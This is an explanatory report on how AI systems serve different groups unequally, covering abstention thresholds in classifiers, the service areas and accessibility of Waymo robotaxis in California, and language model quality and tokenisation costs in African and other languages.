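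In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that many detectors treat the model's uncertainty, or an input's distance from the training data in the model's internal representation, as if it were unfamiliarity. A model may be uncertain about a blurred photograph of an ordinary eye, although it has seen thousands of such eyes, and may confidently mislabel a sharp photograph of a disease missing from its training data. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more data do not correct this mismatch. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) leaves out neural detectors because a learned detector would need training, safety evidence and an ODD of its own.

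### Abstaining when confidence is low

A clinic may care less about whether an image is unfamiliar than about whether the answer is wrong. In selective prediction, also called selective classification, the system answers only when it is confident enough and otherwise abstains, passing the case to a person or another procedure. If c(x) is its confidence in its answer to input x, and t is a threshold that the developer chooses, then:

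- answer if c(x) > t, and abstain otherwise
- answer rate = P(c(x) > t)
- error among answered cases = P(wrong and c(x) > t) / P(c(x) > t)

Many technical papers call the answer rate "coverage", which is easy to confuse with the share of people who can use a system. Raising t lowers the answer rate or leaves it unchanged. It usually lowers the error too, if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones.

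Suppose a system has 10,000 users, of whom 90% belong to group A and 10% to group B:

| | Users | Answered | Wrong answers | Answer rate | Error among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,000 | 8,550 | 171 | 95% | 2% |
| Group B | 1,000 | 600 | 48 | 60% | 8% |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,150 | 219 | 91.5% | 2.4% |

Only 55% of group B get a correct answer, compared with 93% of group A, although the totals look good and are close to group A's figures. Group B also makes up nearly half of the 850 people for whom the system abstains.

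The total error hides group B more thoroughly than its small size would suggest. If a group has share w of the users, answer rate r and error e, then:

total error = sum of (w × r × e) / sum of (w × r)

The total error rate counts only answered cases, so the more often the system abstains on a group, the less that group's errors affect the total. Group B is 10% of users but only 6.6% of answered cases. If the system stopped answering group B altogether, the total error rate would fall to 2.0%. A developer whose only target was this error rate could meet it by not serving group B.

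### Why a higher threshold can widen the gap

Raising the threshold to protect group B can make things worse. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary classifiers on five datasets, used the highest predicted probability as the confidence, and measured each group's accuracy as the threshold rose. According to the Stanford AI Lab's summary, abstention reliably improved average accuracy but could fail to improve accuracy for some groups, or even reduce it.

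Each dataset contained a misleading shortcut. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people were men. In Waterbirds, most water birds appeared in front of water. In CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, medical devices such as drains often appeared alongside the fluid that the model had to find. The other two datasets used text, one for spotting toxic comments and one for judging whether one sentence followed from another. A model that relies on such a shortcut can be confidently wrong about a blond man, or about a patient with fluid and no drain, and a threshold that removes uncertain answers does not remove these errors.

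Jones and colleagues explained the pattern with the margin, which is the model's confidence with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. The system answers when the size of the margin, ignoring the sign, is above the threshold. Suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve. Jones and colleagues proved that, for this and many other symmetric shapes, accuracy among answered cases rises with the threshold if the group starts above 50%, and falls if it starts below. Three invented groups, each with a standard deviation of 1, show what happens when the threshold goes from 0 to 1:

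| Accuracy when the system answers everyone | Answer rate at the higher threshold | Accuracy among answered cases |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 60% | 33% | 68% |
| 40% | 33% | 32% |

The worst-served group loses both answers and accuracy. The middle group gains accuracy, but less than the best-served group, so the gap between them grows from about 24 points to more than 27. When Jones and colleagues trained models to reach similar accuracy in every group before any abstention, abstention raised accuracy in every group, which suggests that the remedy has more to do with training than with the threshold.

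*Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* (2021) proves that abstention improves performance for every group if the model meets a condition called sufficiency, which roughly requires a given score to mean the same thing for every group. This protects people from bad answers, but one group could still get far fewer answers than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that this is likely because uncertainty tends to be concentrated in groups with little training data.

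*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) adds that earlier methods for fair abstention usually check only broad groups, which leaves gaps between smaller ones. Its method decides cases from small subgroups by consistency with the larger groups they belong to, and abstains only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. People in small subgroups should get more answers as a result, but the method, like Herlihy and colleagues' regression, may miss a problem that affects only them.

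### Confidence in English and in other languages

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, measured how abstention affects speakers of 51 languages. In each language, they sent the same 1,000 voice-assistant requests to three commercial services that choose from a list of options and give each option a probability. If the top option's probability reached 0.9, the request went through automatically. Otherwise, it went to a person. When a user asked for the time, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna picked the right option in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English speaker would have got an automatic answer.

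Overall, gpt-6-luna's answer rate was 59% in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. Among the cases it answered, the error rate stayed below 9% in every language on all three services. The threshold prevented most errors, but it also held back many correct answers. Nearly a third of all Swahili requests went to a person even though the model had chosen correctly, compared with 22% in English.

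Lower confidence is appropriate where a model makes more mistakes, so Yao and colleagues also set a separate threshold for each language, aiming for a 5% error rate in each. The answer rate for English was still 17 to 19 percentage points above the average for the other languages. Translating every request into English first reduced the gap to between 7 and 14 points.

Setting a separate threshold for each language also requires test data in that language. To be 90% sure that the error rate is below 5%, a tester needs at least 45 answered cases without a mistake. With 83 labelled examples per language, Yao and colleagues could not certify a threshold for any language on gpt-6-luna, including English. With 300 examples per language, they succeeded in more than half of attempts on the other two services but only 11% on gpt-6-luna.

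The problem is more severe in smaller open models. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven of them, with up to 32 billion parameters, on multiple-choice exam questions in English and 16 African languages. The models gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 82% of the time in English and 60% in the African languages. To keep its error no higher than in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. If its confidence had ranked the same answers perfectly, it could have answered 51%, so poor ranking and low accuracy each account for about half the shortfall.

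Recalibration, a common repair, adjusts a system's confidence scores so that answers given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Grimbly found that it cut the average calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05 but did not change the share of answerable questions. Recalibration moves the scores up or down but keeps them in the same order, so wrong answers near the top stay there. A developer could truthfully report that a system's confidence is well calibrated in Hausa even though the system has to abstain on nearly every question.

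### Where the abstained cases go

Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization*, consider how a clinic should use these methods. The paper argues a position and reports no experiment. Its example is a program that predicts the course of breast cancer and was trained only on women. The clinic can exclude men in advance, or run the program on everyone and use its uncertainty estimates to identify unsuitable cases. Goetz and colleagues warn that these estimates may fail on the same patients as the program, and they want a person involved whenever the result directly affects a patient.

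A rule against using the program on men is far more dependable for men, but a clinic can write such rules only for groups it has thought of. Goetz and colleagues point out that the patients for whom a program is unreliable may not fall into groups defined by sex, age or ethnicity. Clinics therefore have good reason to use both kinds of check. Goetz and colleagues treat withholding a program from some groups as a possible stopgap, and say that the excluded patients should see an expert clinician so that their care is equally good.

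When the program abstains in a hospital with eye specialists, the patient may only have to wait longer, and the specialist may do better than the program would have. In a clinic with no specialist, the patient is turned away without a result. With the answer rates in the example above, this would happen to 5% of group A and 40% of group B. Automated screening is most valuable where specialists are scarce, but those places are also the least able to handle the cases it abstains on.

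*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that institutions could cite a system's uncertainty to justify deferring people they would rather not serve. Without records of who was deferred and what happened to them next, outsiders would struggle to tell this from honest caution, and such records are often missing. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* found that patients were more likely to take up a referral after AI screening, but the studies it reviewed lacked data on ungradable images, so nobody knows how many patients dropped out after the program failed to read their photographs.

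## How robotaxi service areas are drawn, and who is inside them

San Diego got driverless taxis in 2026. In November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had approved an area that included the city, and the California Public Utilities Commission opened that area to paid rides in August 2026. In early September, Waymo began admitting people who had signed up. It opened the service to everyone in October and enlarged the service area soon afterwards. At several points during this expansion, a San Diegan could be inside one of Waymo's boundaries and outside another.

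### From test drives to paid rides

A robotaxi company usually starts in a new city by sending out cars with people at the wheel, who record the streets in detail and watch how the software copes. The company then tests without a driver, applies to carry the public and decides whom to admit. In California, several bodies share these decisions:

| Stage | Who decides | What the decision rests on |
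|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | DMV | A permit that is valid across the state |
| Testing without a driver | DMV | A permit with a published ODD |
| Driverless cars for public use | DMV | The ODD the cars are designed for, and whether they pose an unreasonable risk |
| Free rides (the pilot programme) | CPUC | A DMV permit and 30 days of driving in California |
| Paid rides without a driver | CPUC | A DMV permit, insurance and a passenger safety plan |
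| Airport rides | The airport | Its own consent |
| Invited riders, then everyone | The company | Its own judgement |

An established company can skip much of this when it expands. For San Diego, Waymo needed an amended DMV permit and the CPUC's approval of an updated safety plan. The plan must explain how riders will find the right car, reach a support agent and get help if someone threatens them, and how this will work for people with disabilities. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a set of rule changes that one of its commissioners proposed in September, explains that the 30 days of driving are meant to give a fleet some local experience before it carries passengers. A company that already carries passengers does not have to repeat the 30 days.

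Test evidence therefore matters most at the DMV stage. The CPUC checks how the company will look after its passengers, and at the last stage the company can choose whom to admit.

### Three areas, one inside another

The DMV created the largest area with its approval in November 2025. That area includes the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border, according to *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026). Waymo could still charge for driverless rides only in a much smaller area, covering parts of Los Angeles and a stretch of the Bay Area from San Francisco to San José, and the area it actually served was smaller still.

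On 14 August 2026 the paid area grew to match the ODD. The California Public Utilities Commission gives enough dates in its approval letter to compare this expansion with earlier ones:

| New area | DMV approval | Waymo applies to the CPUC | CPUC approval | Days from DMV to CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 50 |
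| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 63 |
| Most of the remaining Bay Area, Sacramento, Southern California | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 266 |

Waymo caused part of the long wait in the last row by taking 68 days to apply, compared with eight or nine days on the earlier occasions. The CPUC then spent more than six months on the application, and in May it asked Waymo for more information about unaccompanied children and about keeping riders safe when the service breaks down.

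Waymo opened its San Diego service to the public 61 days after the CPUC approved the plan. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported on 2 September that Waymo was gradually letting in people who had signed up in San Diego, Denver and Tampa. On 14 October, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Diego, Tampa or San Antonio could now download the app and order a ride.

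Sacramento and Solano County, where Ruben Brunt lives, also received the same permission on the same day. But Maxwell reported that Waymo would expand gradually and was concentrating on San Diego first. From August onwards, differences in legal permission no longer explained why some Californians had the service and others did not.

### What an objector could argue

Anyone may protest against an application like Waymo's within 20 days. Two San Diego bodies protested against Waymo's, and 29 organisations and individuals wrote in support of it.

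The San Diego Metropolitan Transit System, which runs the buses and trolleys and also regulates taxis, feared that stalled Waymos would block its tracks and routes, citing a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. It also argued that Waymo would damage the taxi trade, and that cities and counties should have a say in whether driverless taxis operate there. Its taxicab advisory committee added that taxis face local regulation that Waymo does not, and asked the CPUC to refuse the application.

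Waymo replied that neither body had found a fault in its safety plan. It said they were trying to reopen questions the CPUC had already settled, including whether to give cities a veto, which the commission had rejected because it would create a patchwork of local rules. CPUC staff, whose task was to check the plan against existing requirements, agreed. They said the DMV was responsible for road safety, while competition and local control belonged in a separate rule-making process. Drivers and local officials have since argued their case in that process, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*.

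The staff seem to have read the rules correctly, and they gave some attention to the fear about breakdowns, which was the subject of one of the two questions they asked Waymo in May. Both objectors were worried about having too many Waymos, and neither protest was about neighbourhoods that Waymo might leave out. Someone could have raised that issue, because a protest may argue that an approval would be discriminatory, provided it does not reopen an earlier decision. The commission has equity goals for driverless services, but it did not require Waymo to show that it would serve any particular district before approving it.

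### Where robotaxis ran in late 2026

Compton counted 14 cities with a Waymo service in early September. At the end of October, Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026) described extensions in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area. In Orlando, the eastern side of the service area nearly doubled. In Nashville, riders could now get to the zoo. San Diego's boundary moved north to La Jolla, taking in Clairemont and University City. This enlarged the local service area by 80%, according to The Korea Daily's *Waymo San Diego* (2026).

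Waymo's competitors are harder to compare with it. Lambert noted that 250 square miles is about the size of Tesla's entire robotaxi service area in Houston, which Tesla had enlarged that same week. Amazon's Zoox builds a vehicle with no driver's controls, and its California permit was for the pilot programme, in which companies may not charge for rides. By 2025, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide were running taxis with nobody at the wheel in parts of several large Chinese cities. Square mileage also leaves out how many cars serve an area and how long people wait, so a large area can still have few cars and long waits.

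Weather can also limit service within all these areas. Widespread snow or the threat of flooding can still halt Waymo's service in California. Denver, where the company could gather evidence on snow, began admitting riders at the same time as San Diego and Tampa but was not among the cities Waymo opened to everyone in October.

A bigger loss was freeway driving, which the California DMV had approved but then banned in November, according to Kelety (2026) in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. A freeway ban leaves the service area unchanged, but it can make the service much less useful to people near the edge. A 20-mile trip takes 20 minutes at 60 miles an hour and 48 minutes at 25, and the car is unavailable to other riders for the extra 28 minutes.

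The Los Angeles Department of Transportation had asked the CPUC to require companies to complete another 30 days of driving whenever they added a new type of road, such as freeways. The proposed decision of September rejected this request on the ground that an operating company already has experience on the road. The DMV's ban came ten weeks later. Another 30 days might not have been enough, because cars may meet few construction zones in a month and mishandle only some of them. But performance on city streets doesn't fully predict performance on freeways, so the department was right to treat a new type of road differently from a few more streets.

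The same proposal would make more ODDs public. The CPUC currently publishes them only for paid services without a driver. Companies in the driverless pilot, and those charging for rides with a safety driver, would also have to submit a map, a list of cities and counties, and their limits on time of day, weather, road type and speed. They would have one business day to report any change. Tesla objected that an ODD contains trade secrets. Waymo, Zoox and Volkswagen argued that the CPUC could rely on the information the DMV already holds. Cities, transport agencies and airports wanted more openness.

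The rule may not be in force. The earliest the CPUC could have voted on it was 8 October. In *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports*, Hale (2026) reported in December that the commission had voted 5–0 to drop its own approval step for airport rides, while still requiring the airport's consent. Airports were part of the September proposal, so this was probably the vote on the whole package, but the commission may have changed the disclosure rule before adopting it. Even if the rule passed unchanged, Waymo's published map would still include Solano County, because the rule covers the ODD rather than the service.

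### Rich and poor neighbourhoods

Critics have most clearly accused Waymo of choosing rich neighbourhoods in Los Angeles. Moulds, in *How Do Self-Driving Vehicles Like Waymo Impact Urban Mobility*, compared a map of the service area from about early 2025 with a map of poverty by census tract. Moulds concluded that Waymo covered affluent places such as Santa Monica, Beverly Hills and Century City and largely left out South and East Los Angeles.

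This is weak evidence because Moulds compared the two maps by eye, calculated nothing and took the service map from a news site. The article is mainly a Native feminist argument about land and infrastructure, which the maps illustrate. The pattern may well have been real, but a comparison like this cannot measure its size or show whether Waymo favored these areas because they were rich or because they had many restaurants, offices and hotels.

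A better study would take a dated service boundary, lay it over census tracts and calculate what share of each group lives inside. The census has figures on income, race and car ownership for every tract, so this is not technically hard. The difficult choice is what to compare the service area with. In an invented example, a company serves 200,000 households, of which 60,000 are poor:

| Comparison area | Poor households | Other households | Share of the poor inside the service area | Share of others inside |
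|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city | 160,000 | 240,000 | 38% | 58% |
| The whole approved ODD | 250,000 | 750,000 | 24% | 19% |

The company favours better-off residents when its service area is compared with the city, but poorer residents when it is compared with the whole ODD, because the outer suburbs are richer than the centre. Both results are correct, so each side of a dispute could quote the one it prefers. The city is probably the fairer comparison for a company that has just launched, since nobody expects it to start in the outer suburbs. The ODD becomes more informative once the company has permission for a whole region and is choosing where to expand.

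Later expansion has changed the Los Angeles dispute without settling it. Lambert reports that the service spread down the coast through Manhattan Beach and Redondo Beach to Torrance in October 2026. Manhattan Beach is one of the richest towns in the county, so a critic could argue that the service still favours wealthy areas. But some of the organisations that supported Waymo's application do not fit the picture of a service for the wealthy, including Homeboy Industries, which employs former gang members in Los Angeles, and TEC Leimert, which takes its name from Leimert Park in South Los Angeles. Their letters show that they wanted the service to grow, but not that it had reached the people they work with.

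Anyone repeating Moulds' exercise would need to give the month of the map as well as the year. San Diego's service area nearly doubled within weeks of opening to everyone, so a study that used the September map would have been out of date before anyone could review it.

### What testing explains, and what demand explains

A company has good reason to test each city before it opens there. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring driverless cars, collected the crash reports that Waymo filed with the federal government between June 2025 and April 2026. Together with the paper's mileage estimates, they give very different rates:

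| Metropolitan area | Crash reports | Estimated driverless miles (millions) | Reports per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 |

These reports include minor bumps and crashes that other drivers caused, so they do not measure how well the cars drive. The Austin figure is probably too high, because the paper divided the miles between cities according to their shares of all driving up to the end of 2025, which gives too few miles to a city whose service has recently grown fast. Even so, dense San Francisco has over twice as many reports per mile as Phoenix, so an insurer or regulator would be unwise to assume that a good record in one city will hold in another.

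Local test miles cannot explain most of the current service map. Waymo's published safety record through December 2025 covered 170.7 million driverless miles in four areas, with 40% of those miles in Phoenix. Nine months later, the company was carrying passengers in 14 cities. It evidently judged that evidence from a few places, plus some local checking, was good enough for many others, and it could presumably do the same for more towns if it chose to.

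About 46 million Americans live in rural areas. Waymo's California ODD includes rural roads and every speed limit, but a company spokesperson told Motor1 that it had "no plans for rural operation at this time" (*Waymo Won't Go Where Americans Need It Most*). Waymo attributed this to demand, saying it was concentrating on places where people already use ride-hailing.

There is a sound economic reason for this. If free taxis are scattered at random over an area, with d of them per square mile, the average straight-line distance from a rider to the nearest one is:

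distance = 1 / (2√d)

If a city neighbourhood has one unoccupied taxi per square mile, the nearest one is about half a mile away. A rural county of 600 square miles would need 600 unoccupied taxis to match that, however few people live there. If the county has a twentieth as many riders per square mile as the neighbourhood, each taxi earns roughly a twentieth as much. The company could use fewer cars and let people wait longer, but then some riders would stop using the service.

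Current ride-hailing use is nevertheless a poor measure of what rural people need. The Motor1 writer, who lives in a small county on the Michigan-Ohio border, booked an Uber days in advance, and the driver cancelled less than an hour before pickup. People who expect cancellations will stop booking, and the records will then show little demand. The writer's partner works in healthcare and often hears from patients, many of them elderly, who are cancelling appointments because they have no way to get there. The county's bus service carries about 6,800 riders a month, but it has no fixed route and limited hours.

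The goMARTI service in Grand Rapids, Minnesota, a town of about 11,000 people, has eight automated vehicles and more than 150 stops over about 20 square miles. It began as a test of driverless technology in winter. It completed over 40,000 trips after its launch in 2022, with average waits of 7 to 11 minutes. State law requires a licensed driver on board, and the vehicles drive themselves about 90% of the time.

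The service works for its riders, but it is not evidence that a rural robotaxi can pay for itself. Forty thousand trips over three or four years is roughly 30 a day for the entire fleet, and the town still has to pay for the drivers. The service does show that snow and sparse population need not rule a place out if someone is willing to run it for reasons other than profit.

### People inside the boundary who still cannot ride

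A census study would count everyone inside the service area as covered, although some of them cannot use the cars. Heuser (2024) interviewed eight representatives of disability organisations for *Don't Keep Us Out of the Revolution!*, a University of California, Berkeley report on robotaxis in the state. They most wanted wheelchair access, or else an equivalent service such as an accessible van. Someone who cannot leave their wheelchair needs an automatic ramp and a way of securing the chair that works without an attendant. Heuser found that neither federal nor state rules required robotaxis to have them.

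The interviewees disagreed about whether the state should intervene. Those worried about safety, access or cost tended to want rules. Those who had worked with the companies often trusted them to make the cars accessible, partly because disabled customers could be profitable. As Heuser says, eight people cannot represent the more than 7 million Californians with disabilities. The interviews also took place when Cruise, a Waymo rival that has since closed, was still part of the discussion. But the problem remained in 2026, when a disability activist complained that Waymo's new service in Nevada broke access law.

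The benefits of a driverless car also differ between disabilities. Judging by their names, three of the organisations that wrote to the CPUC in support of Waymo are for blind people or people with eye disease: the Foundation Fighting Blindness, the LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired, and the National Federation of the Blind of California. None appears to be specifically for wheelchair users. A blind person needs help to find the car but can then ride in an ordinary seat, so a better app removes most of the difficulty. Some wheelchair users need a different vehicle, which the company has to build or buy.

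Other people are excluded for reasons unrelated to the road. Waymo requires account holders in California to be at least 18, and the CPUC has postponed its decision on unaccompanied minors. A 16-year-old without a licence can neither drive nor order a Waymo.

People also need a smartphone. When Waymo said that "anyone" in San Diego could ride, it meant anyone who could download the app. Neither Moulds nor Heuser estimated how many residents this leaves out. Researchers could get a rough figure from census data on smartphone and car ownership. They could focus on households inside the boundary that have neither, since these probably have more to gain from a taxi than most.

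### Slower trips from some neighbourhoods

People who can order a ride may still get worse service than others in the same city. In *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (July 2026), Hu, Zhang and colleagues simulated large driverless fleets on the road networks of Manhattan, Chicago and San Francisco, using journeys from real taxi records. For each trip, they calculated a slowdown, the time the trip took divided by the time it would have taken on empty roads. A trip that takes 30 minutes instead of 10 has a slowdown of 3.

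Congestion affects long and short trips differently, so the researchers compared each trip with others of similar length and averaged the differences for each taxi zone. Neighbouring zones formed clusters that were consistently slower or faster than expected, and the gaps widened as the fleets grew. A trip's starting point mattered more than its destination.

In Manhattan, giving priority to late cars raised the average slowdown to 4.56, compared with 3.45 under an existing method for coordinating the fleet. It also raised the ratio between the worst and best starting zones from 2.4 to 3.4. The late cars still had to get through the same jams. Hu and colleagues had more success with a method that periodically picks the most delayed cars and sends them around places where other cars have recently been waiting. It cut the average slowdown to 2.84 and the ratio to 2.0.

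The method reduced the spread between starting zones by 45% in Manhattan, but by only 8% in Chicago and 3% in San Francisco, where the cars apparently had fewer good alternative routes.

The study was a stress test, not a forecast. Every trip began at the same moment, with more than 10,000 cars in San Francisco alone, and the average trip in Chicago took at least 17 times as long as on empty roads. No real company would run a fleet that way. The study also leaves out the wait before a car arrives, which may be the largest difference between neighbourhoods, and it has no data on residents' income or race. Because the journeys come from old taxi records, districts that taxis used to avoid hardly appear. The study does show that a fleet can perform respectably on average and still serve some places much worse than others, and that a company can reduce the gap without slowing everyone else down.

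### The case for robotaxis as they are

Waymo's supporters can reasonably object that this account focuses on people the service has not reached yet, when those it has reached include many whom ordinary transport serves badly. Scott Young, who chairs the board of a Tampa organisation for people with low vision, said in Waymo's October announcement that transport is the biggest barrier to his clients' independence, and that with Waymo "they get their independence back". Many of his clients used to drive and now have to ask relatives or friends for lifts. Heuser's interviewees also hoped for independence, and for an end to drivers who harass disabled passengers or refuse to take them.

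Waymo chose whom to quote, and one person quoted in the same announcement heads a San Diego seniors' foundation that had also backed Waymo's application to the CPUC. Still, these accounts agree with what Brunt and Claire Stanley told a reporter, and there is little reason to doubt that the service has changed some people's lives, though it is unclear how many. According to federal figures that Motor1 cites, older people who have stopped driving make 15% fewer trips to the doctor than those who still drive. That shows a need, but researchers would need before-and-after records of people's trips to show that robotaxis meet it.

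Models offer a broader, if less direct, kind of evidence. UC ITS's *Robo-taxis Are Likely to Increase Job Accessibility, especially Among Low-Income Households*, from the University of California's transport institute, estimated how much shared driverless taxis would improve Californians' access to work. It valued each person's options with a standard measure called a logsum. In a simple version, if option j has a value V(j) that takes account of its time and cost, and a is the value of one dollar on the same scale, then:

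access in dollars = (1/a) × ln(sum of exp(V(j)))

Adding an option always raises the total, especially for people whose existing options are poor. Suppose that a is 0.1, a car is worth 0, and a bus and a robotaxi are each worth −2. A person with only a car gains $1.27 per trip from the robotaxi, while a person with only the bus gains $6.93. This is one reason to expect larger gains for low-income households, which are less likely to own cars.

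The bus rider's gain is sensitive to the fare, falling to $3.13 if the robotaxi costs $10 more. People outside the service area gain nothing, whatever the model predicts for the state as a whole. The estimate is therefore good evidence that cheap robotaxis in poor neighbourhoods would be valuable, but weaker evidence that Waymo's present service and prices help the poor most.

Access may also depend heavily on who plans the service. *Equity Impacts of Public Transit Network Redesign with Shared Autonomous Mobility Services* (2025) simulated a public transport network rebuilt around shared driverless vehicles. Every income group could reach more jobs than before, and rich suburbs with few buses gained a good deal. People in the lowest income group could reach 2% fewer jobs within 45 minutes than people in households earning over $150,000 when the planners aimed only to increase total access,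 but 5% more when the planners gave priority to equity.

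## How language models serve speakers of different languages

Unlike a robotaxi, a chatbot seldom turns people away, so researchers have to measure how good its answers are. A question in Fijian is likely to get a much worse answer than the same question in German.

### Why quality follows the amount of text

A language model learns by predicting text, so it tends to do best in the languages most common in its training data. Much of that data comes from the web. English makes up about 41% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, while German makes up 6% and Fijian 0.0001%.

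*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) compared each language's share of the archive with the performance of 53 models. Each model translated 50 difficult English sentences into another language and then back into English. Three AI judges compared the two English versions and scored how much of the meaning had survived, from 0 to 1. German averaged 0.88 and Fijian 0.29. Across 29 languages, the score correlated strongly with the logarithm of the language's share (0.86).

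Between German and Fijian, each tenfold drop in a language's share of the archive goes with a drop of about 0.12 in its score. Ten times as much Fijian text would still be only 0.001% of the archive, whereas nobody can supply ten times as much English. The correlation doesn't prove that adding text would raise the score, but if it would, the smallest languages could gain a lot from fairly modest amounts.

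The number of speakers only partly explains how well models handle a language. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers, yet Burkert and colleagues put it in their lowest tier because the Philippine web is largely in English. *Nsanku* (2026), a test of 19 models on Ghanaian languages, also found that translation quality did not simply follow the number of speakers. The kind of text available matters too. Maltese scored about 0.74 despite having one of the smallest web shares in Burkert and colleagues' study, perhaps because it is an official language of the European Union and so has many careful translations.

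Models can also apply what they learn in one language to another, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer. In *Bridging the Gap*, Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama 3 70B extra training on questions in African languages. Its scores rose by an average of 5.6% in the language used for the extra training and by about half as much, 2.9%, in other languages.

A language model's skill in one language does not always transfer well to another in the same family. Swahili and Lingala are both Bantu languages, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, averaged 74% in Swahili and 45% in Lingala on the same three tests, according to figures that Somide (2026) collected in *The African Language Tax*.

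*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) found that models almost always reason in English, whatever language they answer in. This lets a model use knowledge it learned in English to answer a question in Yoruba. It also means that a model can work out the right answer and then express it badly in the user's language.

### How tokenisation raises the price

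Before a model can process a sentence, software cuts it into pieces called tokens. To choose these tokens, developers usually start with single bytes or characters and repeatedly merge the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until they have perhaps 200,000 different tokens. Common English words end up as one token each. Words from languages that are rare in the sample remain split into several tokens, and a single letter in a rare script may take more than one.

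Somide measured the effect in 20 African languages, using translations of the same sentences and 11 tokenisers. Take the sentence "My baby has had a high fever for three days", which has ten words. At Somide's average rates for GPT-5's tokeniser, and if every translation also had ten words, the counts would be:

| Language | Tokens per word | Tokens for ten words | Compared with English | Words that fit in 128,000 tokens |
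|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.22 | 12 | 1.0 | 105,000 |
| Hausa | 1.65 | 16 | 1.4 | 78,000 |
| Swahili | 1.87 | 19 | 1.5 | 68,000 |
| Yoruba | 2.26 | 23 | 1.9 | 57,000 |
| Zulu | 2.75 | 27 | 2.3 | 47,000 |
| Amharic | 8.97 | 90 | 7.4 | 14,000 |
| N'Ko | 10.87 | 109 | 8.9 | 12,000 |

Amharic uses the Ethiopic script, and N'Ko is a West African script for the Manding languages. Their token counts are high mainly because the tokeniser covers these scripts poorly.

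But translations do not all have ten words. Amharic attaches "my" and "for" to the neighbouring word, so an Amharic speaker could write this sentence in about six words, which would take about 54 tokens. Somide treats the ratio of tokens per word as the extra cost of expressing the same meaning, but that cost also depends on the number of words:

token ratio for the same meaning = (tokens per word in Amharic / tokens per word in English) × (words in Amharic / words in English)

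Here it is 7.4 × 0.6, or about 4.4. The penalty is still large, but Somide's figures probably overstate it for languages that express a lot in each word, including Amharic and Zulu.

A higher token count makes answers slower, because a model writes one token at a time. At this ratio, an answer that takes 5 seconds in English would take about 22 seconds in Amharic. Less of a conversation or document also fits in the context window, which limits how much text the model can take into account at once. Companies that build services on a model usually pay by the token. Somide estimated that a service handling a million queries a month, each with 1,000 words in and 1,000 words out, would cost $183,000 a year on GPT-5 in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. Few customers write queries that long, and the word-count problem affects these figures too, but a start-up serving Amharic speakers would still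 face a much larger bill than one serving English speakers.

This penalty results from a design choice, and some developers have reduced it. Google's Gemma 4 tokeniser uses 3.04 tokens per Amharic word, about a third as many as GPT-5's. Most of the tokenisers do equally badly on N'Ko, but Alibaba's Qwen 3 uses about a third fewer tokens than the rest. Burkert and colleagues found that the same Khmer text can cost roughly six times as much with one provider's tokeniser as with another's.

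Researchers disagree about whether languages that need more tokens also get worse answers. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on exam questions in 16 African languages and found that more tokens per word predicted lower accuracy for every model. Somide found no such relationship for GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.04), but with only 15 languages, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so this result does not rule out the effect. A low token count does not guarantee good answers. Wolof needs only 1.5 times as many tokens per word as English, but GPT-4o averaged 37% in Wolof, compared with 59% in Amharic.

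### What tests in African languages found

Africa has the best-documented gaps, largely because African researchers built the tests. Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024), in *IrokoBench*, covered 16 African languages with translated tests of logical inference, general knowledge and school mathematics. Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues (2023), in *AfroBench*, later combined these with other datasets to cover 64 African languages and 15 tasks, including sentiment analysis, summarising news and restoring missing tone marks. For a direct comparison with English, they chose seven tasks and 14 African languages. These are some of the scores for GPT-4o and for Gemma 2 27B, the best open model they tested (one whose weights anyone can download):

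| Task | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, African languages | Gemma 2, English | Gemma 2, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising what a user wants | 86.2 | 78.4 | 84.0 | 31.4 |
| Exam questions | 88.0 | 63.1 | 75.6 | 40.8 |
| School mathematics | 88.8 | 57.3 | 85.6 | 30.6 |
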